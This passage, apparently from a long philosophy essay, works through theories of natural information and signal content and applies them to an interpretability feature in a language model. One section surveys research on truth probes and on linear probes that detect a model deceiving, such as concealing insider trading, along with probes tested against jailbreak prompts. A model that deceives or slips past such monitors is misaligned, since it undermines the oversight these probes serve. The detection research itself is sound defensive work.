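C meets the requirement for the same reason. The feature is active on 95% of Arabic tokens. If the topic made no difference, the feature would be active on 475 of the 500 tokens in Arabic-script sports reports, and its activity would raise the probability of C from 0.05% to 4.75%. The feature is actually active on all 500. The extra 25 may have their own explanation or be luck, but C meets the requirement without them.

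Shea's definitions do not let us choose A on the grounds that the explanation in all three cases mentions Arabic script. They require that some reason sustain the correlation between the signal and a condition, but that reason need not mention that condition alone. In his 2018 theory, Shea chooses among the remaining correlations by how they help explain what the system does.

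## Over which domain must the correlation hold?

The feature's correlation with the news site holds in text collected like the training data and fails in Arabic text from elsewhere. Whether the feature carries information about the site therefore depends on which tokens we count. Every account that uses probabilities has to specify which cases those probabilities cover. Philosophers call this set of cases the domain or the reference class. Millikan returned to this problem for more than a decade, and it eventually changed her view of what natural information is.

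### Millikan's local signs

In *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000), Millikan argued that information based on strict natural laws is too rare to explain what animals do. Animals have to rely on a softer kind, based on correlations. These correlations provide information only if there is a reason why they extend "through a period of time or from one part of a locale to another".

Four years later, in *Varieties of Meaning*, she called this "local information" and the signs that carry it "locally recurrent". Such a sign recurs together with what it signifies only within a limited domain, and an animal can use it successfully only while it stays there. The two may be correlated because one causes the other, directly or indirectly, or because two independent series of events run in parallel. Stegmann gives Millikan's example of magnetic north and oxygen-poor water, which lie in the same direction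 throughout the northern hemisphere although neither direction causes the other.

Millikan required the correlation to be "strong enough to have actually influenced sign use", through either natural selection or learning, but she set no minimum strength. A weak correlation can meet this standard if false alarms do little harm. In his review of the book, Shea points out that failing to avoid a predator is so harmful that an animal benefits from acting on signs that merely make a predator's presence more probable.

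Suppose that an animal uses 1 unit of energy when it flees and loses 200 when it fails to flee from a predator. Fleeing is then better on average whenever the probability of a predator is above 1 in 200. If a certain sound comes with a predator 2% of the time, natural selection could favor fleeing at the sound, even though nearly all of these escapes will be unnecessary. But this holds only if a predator is less likely than 1 in 200 without the sound. Otherwise the animal would do better to flee all the time, with or without the sound.

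The example bears on Stegmann's question of whether "correlation" in Millikan's theory means degree of coincidence or probability raising. Millikan writes only about the correlation's strength, and her examples, such as bee dances and beavers' tail splashes, fit both readings. But if a correlation has to influence use, it will usually have to raise a probability as well.

Stegmann also notes that Millikan's standard is in the past tense, so a correlation that an animal could use, but that has never affected any animal's behavior, does not meet it. On this reading, correlations exist whether or not anything uses them, but they become information only for the organisms whose evolution or learning they have shaped. This departs from the usual idea of natural information, and a referee of Stegmann's paper preferred to read Millikan as requiring only that the correlation be usable.

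The stricter reading helps anyone who wants determinate content. A sign correlates with many things, but perhaps only a few of those correlations have influenced how an animal uses it. Stegmann infers that local information is about those few things, not about whatever correlates most strongly with the sign. To apply this to the running example, we would have to find out which of the feature's correlations shaped the network's use of it. If two conditions always occurred together during training, the history of use would not let us choose between them.

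As *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* explains, a sign's function on Millikan's theory is the effect that accounts for why signs of that kind continue to be produced. The information a sign carries depends on its cause, which is not one of its effects, so carrying information is not the sign's function.

### The bacterium and the star

Shea proposed that a signal carries information when it raises a probability for a reason "within some spatio-temporal domain". Millikan objected in 2007 that he had not explained how to choose the domain, so his definition did not pick out anything definite. Her example was a bacterium, which Scarantino names Little John.

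Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets, called magnetosomes, that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. Northern bacteria swim toward magnetic north. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward in that direction, so they reach deeper water, which contains less oxygen. In the southern hemisphere the field slopes upward toward the north, and the bacteria there swim toward magnetic south.

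Some invented figures show why the domain matters. Suppose the water toward magnetic north has less oxygen than the water toward magnetic south in 95% of places in the northern hemisphere and 5% of places in the southern. A direction chosen at random from these two would lead to less oxygen half the time. In the northern hemisphere, the magnetosomes' pointing in a direction raises the probability that it leads to less oxygen from 0.5 to 0.95. In the southern hemisphere, it lowers the probability to 0.05. If we count both hemispheres equally, the probability stays at 0.5, so the magnetosomes carry no information about oxygen.

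For a region in which a share n of the places are northern, the probability is

0.95n + 0.05(1 − n) = 0.05 + 0.9n

We can get any probability between 0.05 and 0.95 by drawing the region differently. Millikan imagined a region shaped like a Star of David with Little John at its center. He lives in that region as truly as he lives in the northern hemisphere. If only 30% of the star is in the northern hemisphere, the probability is 0.32, and the magnetosomes become a sign of more oxygen toward the north.

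Shea's revised definition of 2018 excludes this star because it requires the signal to change the probability in the same direction, for the same reason, throughout the region. It does not exclude a star drawn entirely within the northern hemisphere. Real correlations vary from place to place, so two northern regions that both contain Little John could give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.8. We could then use the definition to determine whether the signal makes less oxygen more likely, but not how much more likely.

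### The samples behind a sign

Millikan answered this question in *Natural information, intentional signs and animal communication* (2013). She proposed that the right reference class consists of the samples that the animal or its species has actually drawn on in coming to use the sign. Little John's ancestors lived in certain northern waters, and the correlation in those waters explains why he swims north. A star is outside the reference class because no bacterium's ancestors took samples there.

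Millikan's answer required giving up the belief that natural information exists in the world independently of its users. She acknowledged that it "changes the game quite radically" for anyone who had hoped to find user-independent information. In *Natural Signs*, published the year before, she had already claimed that treating information as something a particular animal can use solves the reference-class problem. She kept the requirement that the connection not be accidental and continued to hold that a sign carries information only about what is actually the case.

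Scarantino finds her proposal insightful but thinks it brings her close to his own theory. He argues that probabilities relative to sampled frequencies are one case of probabilities relative to background data. He prefers the more general version because frequencies are often missing and are rarely the only data that matter. For example, someone wondering whether Suzy is home from school might also know that her violin recital ends at three o'clock.

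This is arithmetically correct, since counting only northern places gives the same probability as adding "we are in the northern hemisphere" to the background data. But the two versions may give different results for an organism that has moved. Suppose a ship carries Little John to the southern ocean in its ballast water. He still swims north, which now takes him up toward the oxygen. On Millikan's view, he has left the domain in which his magnetosomes carried local information. On Scarantino's view, their pointing north makes it likely that there is less oxygen in that direction if the background data include only what was true of his ancestors' waters, but unlikely if they include his new location.

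Scarantino recommends using the data available to the organism, but it is hard to say what data a bacterium has. Its history, however, explains its behavior, so for simple organisms Millikan's narrower proposal seems more useful than Scarantino's general one.

Her proposal still needs something to connect past samples with new cases, since neither Little John nor his ancestors have ever been in tomorrow's water. Millikan had supplied the connection in 2004, in a passage that Stegmann quotes. Like Shea, she required that the correlation hold for a reason that also applies to the new cases. The domain starts from the samples and extends as far as that reason applies. The history can also be ambiguous. If Little John's recent ancestors lived in one bay and his remote ancestors lived all over the North Atlantic, "the samples" might mean those from the bay or those from the whole ocean.

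### Signs that occur only once

Millikan had a further reason for giving up correlation as the basis of natural information. In her view, significant correlations need many repetitions, yet some signs happen only once. For example, the fizzing of a particular bomb is a sign that it is about to explode, but that bomb has no series of fizzings and explosions from which to calculate a frequency. Philosophers of probability call this the problem of the single case.

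In 2013, she therefore replaced correlation with the idea of a pattern that repeats for a reason. An ordinary correlation is a small pattern that repeats many times. A large, detailed pattern may need to repeat only once, because the more detail it has, the less likely its repetition is an accident. For instance, two copies of a long poem found in neighboring houses would be good evidence of a common source.

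Scarantino answers, as he did about Suzy's mitten, that the fizzing can be evidence of an explosion even if it happens only once.

This removes the need for repetitions of that exact event, but anyone who judges that the bomb will probably explode is relying on what they know about fuses, or about bombs in general. The bomb belongs to many classes, such as army bombs, old bombs and bombs that have been lying in water, and fizzing may be a better sign of an explosion in some than in others. Scarantino can reply that we should use all the relevant data we have. A person with a lot of data can follow that advice, but it doesn't help much with a bacterium or a network.

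Millikan's *Beyond Concepts* (2017) concerns an earlier step in the same process. Before an animal can learn from repeated encounters with something, it has to recognize that it has encountered the same thing again. If so, which cases an animal learns from together depends on what it can recognize as the same, and its samples are not sorted into classes beforehand.

### Is the training data a network's domain?

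A language model's history resembles Little John's in that correlations in its training text can influence how its later layers use a feature, as Millikan's standard requires. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, engineers train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The pretraining data are the obvious candidate for the model's domain.

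That history usually continues after pretraining, when engineers fine-tune the network on much less text of a different kind, such as conversations with an assistant. Fine-tuning can change the network's behavior considerably, yet its data hardly matter if every token counts equally. Perhaps samples should be weighted by their influence instead. Millikan's standard suggests this but doesn't specify how to add up the effects of different stages. In reinforcement learning, where engineers reward a network for good answers, the network also writes much of the text it learns from, so its samples depend partly on what it was already like.

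Researchers often measure a feature on another set of text that they chose, and users later give the model text that no researcher selected. The running example shows how much the choice of domain matters. In the original million tokens, the feature was active on 95% of Arabic-script tokens, about 5.2% of tokens in other non-Latin scripts, and about 0.02% of the rest. We can keep those rates fixed, treat the original million tokens as pretraining data, and change only the mixture of text.

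| Domain | Share in Arabic script (A) | Share in non-Latin script (B) | P(A given active) | P(B given active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 0.8% | 5% | 76% | 98% |
| Fine-tuning on mostly English conversations | 0.01% | 0.1% | 27% | 40% |
| A researcher's test set, half Arabic and half English | 50% | 50% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Deployment, mainly to readers of Chinese and Russian | 1% | 61% | 23% | 99.8% |
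| All-Arabic corpus | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The feature very rarely responds to text in Latin script, but the fine-tuning data contain so much of it that these false alarms outnumber the correct responses. Activity in the fine-tuning data multiplies the probability of Arabic script by about 2,700, compared with 95 in the pretraining data, but the final probability is still lower than in the pretraining data.

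The researcher's test set makes the feature look like a nearly perfect sign of Arabic script. But the set contains no other non-Latin script, so A and B cover the same tokens, and no measurement on this set could distinguish them. Among the deployment inputs, 77% of the active tokens are not in Arabic script, so someone who had named the feature based on the test set would be badly misled.

In the all-Arabic corpus, the feature is active on 950,000 of the million tokens but carries no information about A, because the probability of Arabic script is 1 whether or not the feature is active. We got the same result earlier by adding "the token is in Arabic script" to Scarantino's background data. The network may be doing what it did with Arabic text during pretraining, when the same activity was a good sign of A. The two claims about what the feature's activity indicates are compatible because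 they concern different domains.

The best domain depends on what we want to explain or predict. To explain why the later layers respond to the feature as they do, we need the data they were trained on. To predict how often a monitoring system based on the feature will be right, we need the deployment inputs. Arabic script is more probable with the feature than without it in every domain except the all-Arabic one. An account that requires only probability raising therefore gives a fairly stable answer for A, but an account that also requires A to be likely gives different answers in different domains.

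### Truth probes and negated sentences

The table assumes that the feature's response to each kind of text never changes. A correlation can change more drastically if a direction responds to something that correlates positively with the intended property in one kind of text and negatively in another. This seems to have happened with early probes for truth.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained small classifiers to distinguish true from false sentences using a network's activations. The sentences covered topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. When they tested the classifiers on a topic left out of training, average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the network. The classifiers had apparently found a correlation with truth that held beyond their training topics.

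Later that year, Levinstein and Herrmann tested this approach in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* by adding "not" to sentences of the same sort, which makes true sentences false and false ones true. Classifiers trained on the original sentences did poorly on the negated ones. The networks in these experiments are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about what current models represent, but they do show that a classifier can do well on new topics and still do poorly on a new grammatical form.

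Marks and Tegmark suggested an explanation in *The Geometry of Truth*, also from 2023. A direction might track how closely the things mentioned in a sentence are associated. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" mention the same two closely associated places, but only the first is true. Association is a good sign of truth among simple affirmative sentences but a sign of falsehood among negated ones. They found that training a probe on statements together with their opposites helped it generalize.

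In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, reported evidence for two directions in several language models. One separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation. The other also separates them, but it reverses when the statement is negated. A simplified calculation shows what happens to a probe that combines the two. Let g be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. Let p equal g for affirmative statements and −g for negated ones. A probe that adds them gives

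g + p = 2g for affirmative statements, and g + p = 0 for negated statements.

This probe classifies affirmative statements perfectly but is useless on negated ones. If it gave more weight to p than to g, it would classify true negated statements as false. Training on affirmative statements alone could not correct it, because g and p are identical for those statements. Bürger and colleagues used both kinds of statement to build a classifier that distinguishes true from false statements with about 94% accuracy.

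Affirmative and negated sentences are like the two hemispheres in Millikan's example. The first probe's output carries information about truth in one domain and may carry none, or the opposite, in another. But her appeal to a user's history is harder to apply to a probe, because researchers chose the training sentences and fitted the probe's direction to them, and the network itself may never have used that direction. The probe's failure on negated sentences therefore doesn't show that the network lacked a better direction, and the later work suggests that some networks had one.

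Some probes perform much better outside their training data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, 2025) trained probes on simple cases in which the model Llama 3.3 70B followed instructions to be honest or deceptive, or played a role, then tested them on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading. On the test sets, a probe had a 96% to 99.9% chance of scoring a deceptive response higher than an honest one. This is good evidence that the correlation extends to those situations, though the researchers did not consider the probes reliable enough to be a robust defense against deception.

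### Do learned features travel better than probes?

An autoencoder finds its features without labels, so we might expect them to depend less on the quirks of a labeled training set. Researchers can test this by training one probe on the autoencoder's feature values and another on the network's ordinary activations, then comparing the two probes on a different kind of text.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues did so in a 2025 study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and tested conditions where the features might be expected to help, including scarce data, wrong labels and a change in the kind of text between training and testing. Probes trained on autoencoder features had no consistent advantage over ordinary methods, and they did not handle the change in text any better.

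Google DeepMind's interpretability team obtained a clearer negative result in the same year. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, the team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests and tested them on both familiar and new kinds of request. The new kinds included "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect on both. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One that used about twenty features fit the training data and worked on further requests of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the new kinds.

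The autoencoder has its own domain, since engineers train it on a particular selection of the network's activations. When the DeepMind team trained autoencoders further on chat data, the gap between the two sorts of probe shrank by about half. Part of the gap was therefore probably due to a mismatch between the text used to train the autoencoder and the text used in the task. The rest might come from information that the autoencoder loses when it rebuilds the activations, or from features that merely happened to accompany harmful intent in the training requests, but we can't tell which from this comparison.

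A feature's correlation can also extend well beyond the autoencoder's training data. Claude 3 Sonnet's own training included images, but Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders for it on text alone. Their Golden Gate Bridge feature was still active on pictures of the bridge. Anyone who took the autoencoder's training text to be the feature's whole domain would have had no reason to expect this.

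## What content does Skyrms's measure give a signal?

After choosing a domain, we still have to decide how to use the probabilities it gives us. Shea's definitions, like Scarantino and Piccinini's, deal with one condition at a time and depend on whether the signal changes its probability. Brian Skyrms instead defines a signal's content by its effect on the probabilities of all the possible states of the world together. The feature in the running example would then have a single content, a list of numbers.

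Skyrms worked with a model of communication that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. *Signals* (Skyrms 2008), a draft of the book he published in 2010, describes the model as a two-player game. The sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one correct act, and both players earn a payoff if the receiver chooses it and nothing otherwise.

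The signals have no meaning at the start. Lewis explained how rational players could maintain a system in which each signal goes with one state, and Skyrms showed that much simpler players can arrive at one. Suppose the sender has an urn of colored balls for each state, and the receiver has one for each signal. The sender chooses a signal by drawing a ball from the urn for the current state, and the receiver chooses an act by drawing from the urn for that signal. After each success, both players add another ball of the color they drew to the urn they drew it from. With two equally probable states, two signals and two acts, these players converge on perfect signaling with probability 1.

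In a neural network, we could treat the earlier layers as the sender and the later layers as the receiver. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, reports that Skyrms counts interactions between neurons as signaling, but Godfrey-Smith himself doubts whether neurons in brains like ours fit the sender-receiver model. We can apply Skyrms's measure without settling this, because it needs only the probabilities of the states with and without the signal.

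### The content vector

For each state, Skyrms compares its probability given the signal with its overall probability, using the same log-ratio that Scarantino later adopted:

log2 [P(state | signal) / P(state)]

The content vector is the list of these entries, one for each state. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems* (2014), gives an example with four states: an eagle nearby, a leopard nearby, a snake nearby, or none of these. One alarm call has the vector ⟨1, 0.26, −1.32, −1.32⟩. We get these numbers if each state has a probability of 0.25 beforehand and the call changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1.

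In *The flow of information in signaling games* (2010), Skyrms distinguishes this content from the quantity of information in the signal. The quantity is the average of the entries, weighted by the probabilities given the signal. Statisticians call it the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the alarm call it is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.26 + 0.1 × (−1.32) + 0.1 × (−1.32) ≈ 0.31 bits.

The quantity of information is zero only if the signal leaves every probability unchanged. It measures how much the probabilities changed but not which states became more probable, so two calls about different predators could have the same quantity but different vectors.

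We can also calculate each entry in the opposite direction. The probability that the state and the signal occur together equals P(state | signal) × P(signal), and it also equals P(signal | state) × P(state). Setting these equal and dividing by P(state) × P(signal) gives

P(state | signal) / P(state) = P(signal | state) / P(signal).

The left side is the ratio in Skyrms's definition. The right side is the likelihood (how often the signal occurs in that state) divided by how often the signal occurs overall. *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information* (Isaac 2017) gives the same derivation in defending a similar theory. Since a likelihood can't be more than 1, no entry can exceed log2 [1 / P(signal)].

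Philosophers usually think of content as a proposition, which can be expressed with a "that" clause. Skyrms treats propositional content as a special case. If a signal never occurs in some state, the ratio for that state is 0 and Skyrms writes its entry as −∞. The signal rules that state out, and its propositional content is that one of the remaining states obtains. In another of Birch's examples, a signal has the vector ⟨1.26, 0.68, −∞, −∞⟩, so its propositional content is that the world is in state 1 or state 2. The vector also shows that the signal raises the probability of state 1 by a larger factor than that of state 2, which the proposition omits.

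LaCroix, in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, calls this approach the standard way to describe what signals carry.

### The feature's vector

Skyrms's states have to be mutually exclusive, so we need to separate the three nested candidates in the running example. This gives four states.

| State of the token | Overall probability | Given that the feature is active | Share of the state's tokens that are active | Entry in bits |
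|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic-script sports report | 0.05% | 5% | 100% | +6.64 |
| Other Arabic script | 0.75% | 71% | 94.7% | +6.56 |
| Other non-Latin script | 4.2% | 22% | 5.2% | +2.39 |
| Latin script | 95% | 2% | 0.02% | −5.57 |

The last column gives the content of the feature's activity. Weighting its entries by the third column and adding them gives the quantity of information, about 5.41 bits. The feature is active on 1% of all tokens, so the highest possible entry is log2 100, or about 6.64 bits. The entry for sports reports reaches this maximum because the feature is active on every token in them.

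No entry is −∞, so the feature's activity has only the trivial propositional content that the token is in one of the four states. If the feature had never been active on Latin script, the content would have been that the token is in a non-Latin script, but 200 stray activations out of 10,000 are enough to remove that content. The feature's inactivity, however, does have substantive propositional content. The feature is never inactive on an Arabic-script sports report, so its inactivity rules that state out, even though it carries less than 0.01 bits of information.

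All these results depend on how we divided up the tokens. If we use only two states, "Arabic" and "not Arabic", the vector is ⟨+6.57, −2.05⟩ and the quantity falls to about 4.50 bits. Tokens in Greek or Hebrew script then move from a state that the feature's activity makes more probable, in the four-state version, to one that it makes less probable.

| Division into states | Quantity of information |
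|---|---|
| Non-Latin script, Latin script | 4.10 bits |
| Arabic script, not Arabic script | 4.50 bits |
| The four states above | 5.41 bits |
| Each of the million tokens as its own state | 6.64 bits |

Splitting a state can raise the quantity but can't lower it. The last row is the limiting case, where the feature's activity rules out 990,000 states and has the very specific propositional content that the token is one of the 10,000 on which the feature is active. This is true of every active token, but a researcher can't learn from it what those tokens have in common.

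Skyrms's account therefore gives a determinate content only once someone has chosen the states. In a Lewis game, whoever builds the model lists the states at the start. For a feature, drawing up that list is a large part of deciding what the feature could indicate. Even with the list fixed, the content is the whole vector, and the account has no rule for naming it by its highest entry. Such a rule would select sports reports, which make up 5% of the active tokens.

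The vector also reflects every correlation, whatever its source. The feature is active on 95% of the tokens from the news site in the earlier example, so the site would have an entry of +6.57, the same as Arabic script. Calcott, Pocheville and Griffiths (2020) argue in *Signals that make a difference* that the way Skyrms talks about signaling networks is in tension with his formal measure. He suggests that signals affect what happens downstream, but the measure depends only on how often signals and states occur together.

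### Changes in probability or new probabilities?

Godfrey-Smith objects that Skyrms's content is not what a receiver needs. A receiver that can learn from a signal how the world probably is gains nothing by also learning how the probabilities have changed, but if it learns only the changes, it can't tell what to do. He therefore considers identifying the content with the list of probabilities given the signal. For the feature's activity, that list would be ⟨0.05, 0.71, 0.22, 0.02⟩.

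As we saw with Scarantino's theory, a list of this kind gives content even to a signal that changes nothing. Godfrey-Smith answers with the example of a weather report. Suppose the chance of rain is 50% before anyone hears the report. A forecast of 50% leaves that chance unchanged, but it still has content because other forecasts would have given different chances. If none of the available signals ever changed the probabilities, we could say they weren't signals at all.

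In Skyrms's defense, a receiver that already knows the starting probabilities can calculate the new ones from the vector. With only two states, it doesn't even need to know them. Let r₁ and r₂ be the two ratios whose logarithms make up the vector, and let p be the starting probability of the first state. The new probabilities must add up to 1, so

p × r₁ + (1 − p) × r₂ = 1, which gives p = (1 − r₂) / (r₁ − r₂).

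For "Arabic" and "not Arabic", the ratios are 95 and 0.242, and the formula correctly gives p = 0.008. With three or more states, though, different starting probabilities can produce the same vector. The vector ⟨1, −1, 0⟩ could describe a change from probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. It could also describe a change from 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first state is unlikely after the signal in the first case and likely in the second, so Godfrey-Smith's objection holds in general.

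Scarantino objects that the vector leaves out the names of its states as well as the probabilities. Two signals about completely different subjects could both have the vector ⟨1, 3.4, −1, −1⟩ and would then have the same content, which he finds unacceptable. He concedes in a footnote that Skyrms could fix this by adding the names. But researchers studying a feature are trying to find those names, and they would have to supply them before calculating anything.

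Godfrey-Smith doesn't insist on either list. He thinks the word "content" leads us to picture meaning as something inside a signal, when a signal may have many relations to the world that matter for different purposes. A signal might greatly raise the probability of one state and barely change that of another, yet the sender and receiver might keep using it because of its link to the second state. He later helped to develop this idea into a theory of functional content.

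### Can a signal be false?

For Skyrms, a signal contains misinformation when it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of one that isn't actual. With our four states, every activation of the feature contains misinformation, because it raises the probability of three states and at most one of them is actual. On a token from an Arabic-script poem, for example, the activation also raises the probability of an Arabic-script sports report. If the only states are "Arabic" and "not Arabic", the same activation contains no misinformation.

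Godfrey-Smith criticizes a similar result in Skyrms's book, where a sender uses the same signal in states 1 and 2 because telling them apart would help the receiver and harm the sender. Skyrms calls the signal a half-truth because, when sent in state 1, it also raises the probability of state 2. Godfrey-Smith replies that the signal means "state 1 or state 2", which is true, so the sender has withheld information without saying anything misleading. This seems right, and it applies even more strongly to a feature, which is often active on several kinds of text.

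He suggests measuring instead how far the probabilities given the signal are from the truth. The distance is −log2 q, where q is the probability of the actual state given the signal. It is zero if the signal makes the actual state certain, and 1 bit if q is 0.5. For the feature, the distance is 0.49 bits on ordinary Arabic text, 2.18 on other non-Latin text, 4.32 on Arabic-script sports reports and 5.64 on Latin text. The distance is greater on Arabic sports reports than on other non-Latin text such as Hebrew because the feature's activity makes "sports report" improbable. If the only states are "Arabic" and "not Arabic", the distance on those sports reports falls to 0.40 bits.

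Neither measure of error allows a signal to be false in the way a sentence can be. Birch argues that on Skyrms's account, a signal's propositional content can never be false. To be false, a signal would have to rule out some state and then occur in that state. But a signal rules out a state only if the state has zero probability given the signal, and Skyrms identifies probabilities with frequencies. A single occurrence of the signal in that state would make that frequency greater than zero, so the signal would not have ruled the state out.

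Vervet monkeys sometimes give their leopard call at a cheetah. On Skyrms's account, the call doesn't rule out cheetahs, so its propositional content is at most that there is a leopard or a cheetah or something else that prompts the call. We therefore can't say, as we might want to, that the call falsely means that there is a leopard. Skyrms can't easily reply that this is only natural meaning, which everyone expects to be true, because he holds that all meaning is natural. Birch doesn't want to treat a probability of 0.01 as near enough to zero, because he accepts Dretske's arguments, described earlier, that thresholds below 1 fail for conjunctions and for chains of signals.

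Birch proposes to base a signal's propositional content on the information it *would* carry in a nearby, ideal situation. At a *separating equilibrium*, evolution has no tendency to change the players' strategies, and each state has its own signal, which senders use only in that state. The signal's propositional content is whatever it would not rule out at the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's current behavior. If no such equilibrium exists, we look for the smallest change to the game, such as to the cost of signaling, that would create one.

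He illustrates this with the Philip Sidney game, in which a sender is either healthy or needy and a donor decides whether to give the sender water. Signaling reduces the sender's fitness, and water helps a needy sender more than a healthy one. Under some conditions, the population settles into an equilibrium in which needy senders always signal and healthy ones sometimes do. If half the senders are needy and healthy ones signal 40% of the time, a signal raises the probability of need from 0.5 to about 0.71. The signal rules out neither state, so Skyrms's account gives it no substantive propositional content. The nearest separating equilibrium is usually the one in which only needy senders signal. In that case, according to Birch, the signal means that the sender is needy, and a healthy sender's signal is false.

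Birch acknowledges that it may be unclear which equilibrium is nearest. He also describes a deeper difficulty, the *partition problem*. If leopards and cheetahs count as separate states, the vervets are not at a separating equilibrium, because they use the same call for both. If we combine them into one state, "large feline predator", the vervets may already be at a separating equilibrium, and the call they give when they see a cheetah is true. Birch has no solution and notes that the problem affects every theory of content based on information theory.

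In the running example, if we treat the feature's activity and inactivity as two signals, a separating equilibrium requires exactly two states. If we choose "Arabic" and "not Arabic", the feature is active on all and only Arabic tokens in the nearest such equilibrium, so its activity means "Arabic script". If we start with "non-Latin" and "Latin", it means "non-Latin script", and if we start with "Arabic-script sports report" and everything else, it means "Arabic-script sports report". Birch's repair allows the feature to be mistaken, but the content it assigns still depends on which pair of states we choose.

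One possible solution Birch mentions is to count two states as the same if they give the same payoffs in all circumstances, but he worries that in nature payoffs depend on very fine differences. The same worry applies to a language model. Its closest equivalent to a payoff in pretraining is success in predicting the next token, and small differences between two passages can change which token comes next.

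### Contexts of common interest

Skyrms later accepted that content and information can differ. In *Propositional content in signals*, Skyrms and Barrett (2019) discuss female fireflies of the genus *Photuris*, which imitate the mating signal of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. The flash carries roughly the information that either a receptive *Photinus* female or a hungry predator is present. If the flash also meant this, it could never be false, and biologists could not call the predator's flash deceptive.

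Skyrms and Barrett propose to determine a signal's content only from contexts where sender and receiver have a common interest. A receptive *Photinus* female and a male both benefit if he approaches, so the flash means that the sender is a receptive *Photinus* female. Similarly, the name of a luxury brand doesn't get its meaning from people selling fake handbags, even if they account for most of its use.

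They also simulated how lying might develop. A sender and receiver first learned signals for "predator" and "no predator" by adding balls to urns. The sender then acquired an extra module that could send the "predator" signal when there was no predator and a chance to steal food. It typically learned to lie in just those circumstances, and the signals kept their meanings. But when chances to lie made up much more than a quarter of all plays, the lies eventually undermined the meanings.

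Skyrms and Barrett's proposal usually agrees with Birch's, but they describe a case in which the two differ. In a game of common interest with three equally probable states, a sender uses signal 1 in both state 1 and state 2. In state 3, it uses signal 2 in 49% of cases and signal 3 in the rest. In the nearest separating equilibrium, the sender uses signal 2 in state 2, so on Birch's account signal 2 means state 2, even though the actual sender never uses it in that state. Skyrms and Barrett hold that it means state 3, which is much more plausible.

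Their account helps less with a feature. Ordinary pretraining adjusts all of a network's layers to reduce the same prediction error, so the earlier and later layers have nothing corresponding to a conflict of interest. Restricting the evidence to contexts of common interest therefore excludes none of the feature's activations. Skyrms and Barrett do allow us to disregard infrequent mistakes when behavior is close to an equilibrium. If we disregard only the 200 activations on Latin script, the content is "non-Latin script", and if we also disregard the 2,200 on other non-Latin scripts, it is "Arabic script". They don't define "close" precisely enough to decide between these two contents.

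### Vectors for words

Isaac defends the content vector on practical grounds. He extends it from signals in a game to any set of events with stable probabilities. Smoke, for example, has a vector with high entries for fire and low visibility and a negative entry for thunderstorms. Events with similar vectors have similar meanings, as do dark clouds and low air pressure, which both make rain more likely.

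He finds evidence for this view in a 2007 study by Bullinaria and Levy, who built word vectors by counting which other words occurred near each word in a large body of text. They compared many ways of turning the counts into vectors by testing the results on tasks such as choosing synonyms in an English test for foreign learners. The best method used the same log-ratios as Skyrms's vector, but replaced every negative entry with zero. Vectors of probabilities, which correspond to Godfrey-Smith's alternative, did less well.

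With the negative entries left in, however, the vectors performed worst of all the kinds compared. Isaac blames limited data, since two words may fail to occur together in a sample merely because both are rare. This is plausible, because dropping negative entries helped more when Bullinaria and Levy used a smaller body of text. But propositional content on Skyrms's account depends entirely on negative entries, those equal to −∞, so the experiment supports only the vector's other entries. It also concerned similarity between words, so it doesn't address Godfrey-Smith's point about what a receiver needs in order to act.

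Isaac, like Scarantino, starts from the idea that a signal can truly indicate a change in probability even when the probable state doesn't obtain. But he adds that a mismatch could arise if the probabilities that gave a signal its content have changed by the time it occurs. For example, the feature's activity adds 6.57 bits to Arabic script in the pretraining data, but only about 4.5 among the deployment inputs in the previous section, which came mainly from readers of Chinese and Russian. If pretraining fixed the content, every activation in deployment overstates the change in probability, including those on Arabic text. Isaac leaves a full account of this kind of error to future research.

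## Does the choice of measure change the content?

Skyrms, Scarantino and Isaac all use the log-ratio to measure how much a signal changes a probability. Philosophers who study evidence have proposed many other measures. The choice of measure usually doesn't affect whether a piece of evidence counts as supporting a hypothesis, but it often affects which of several hypotheses the evidence supports most. So if we name a feature after the condition its activity supports most, the name can depend on the measure.

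### Five measures

Let S be the feature's being active and H a candidate condition.

The *probability given the signal*, P(H | S), is what Stegmann calls the degree of coincidence and Scarantino calls overall support. Dretske required it to be 1. Godfrey-Smith's alternative to the content vector is a list of these probabilities.

The *difference measure* is P(H | S) − P(H). None of the accounts so far officially uses it, but Stegmann comes close by describing probability raising in percentage points. He subtracts P(H | not-S) instead of P(H), but the two differences are similar for a feature that is active on only 1% of tokens.

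The *log-ratio measure* is log2 [P(H | S) / P(H)].

The *likelihood ratio* is P(S | H) / P(S | not-H), or how many times more often the feature is active when H holds than when it doesn't. It is also the factor by which the signal multiplies the odds of H. For example, the odds of Arabic script are 8 to 992 for a random token and 76 to 24 for a token that activates the feature, about 393 times higher. None of the theories of natural information described so far relies on this ratio, but many philosophers of evidence support it.

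The *mutual information* between S and H is an average over all tokens, including those on which the feature is inactive. The feature can be active or inactive and the condition can hold or fail, which gives four combinations. We multiply each combination's probability by its log-ratio and add the four results. *Representation in large language models* uses this measure in its information condition. The measure also suits theories that identify a signal's content with whatever the signal depends on most strongly.

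| Measure | A: Arabic script | B: non-Latin script | C: Arabic-script sports report | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given the signal | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.05 | B |
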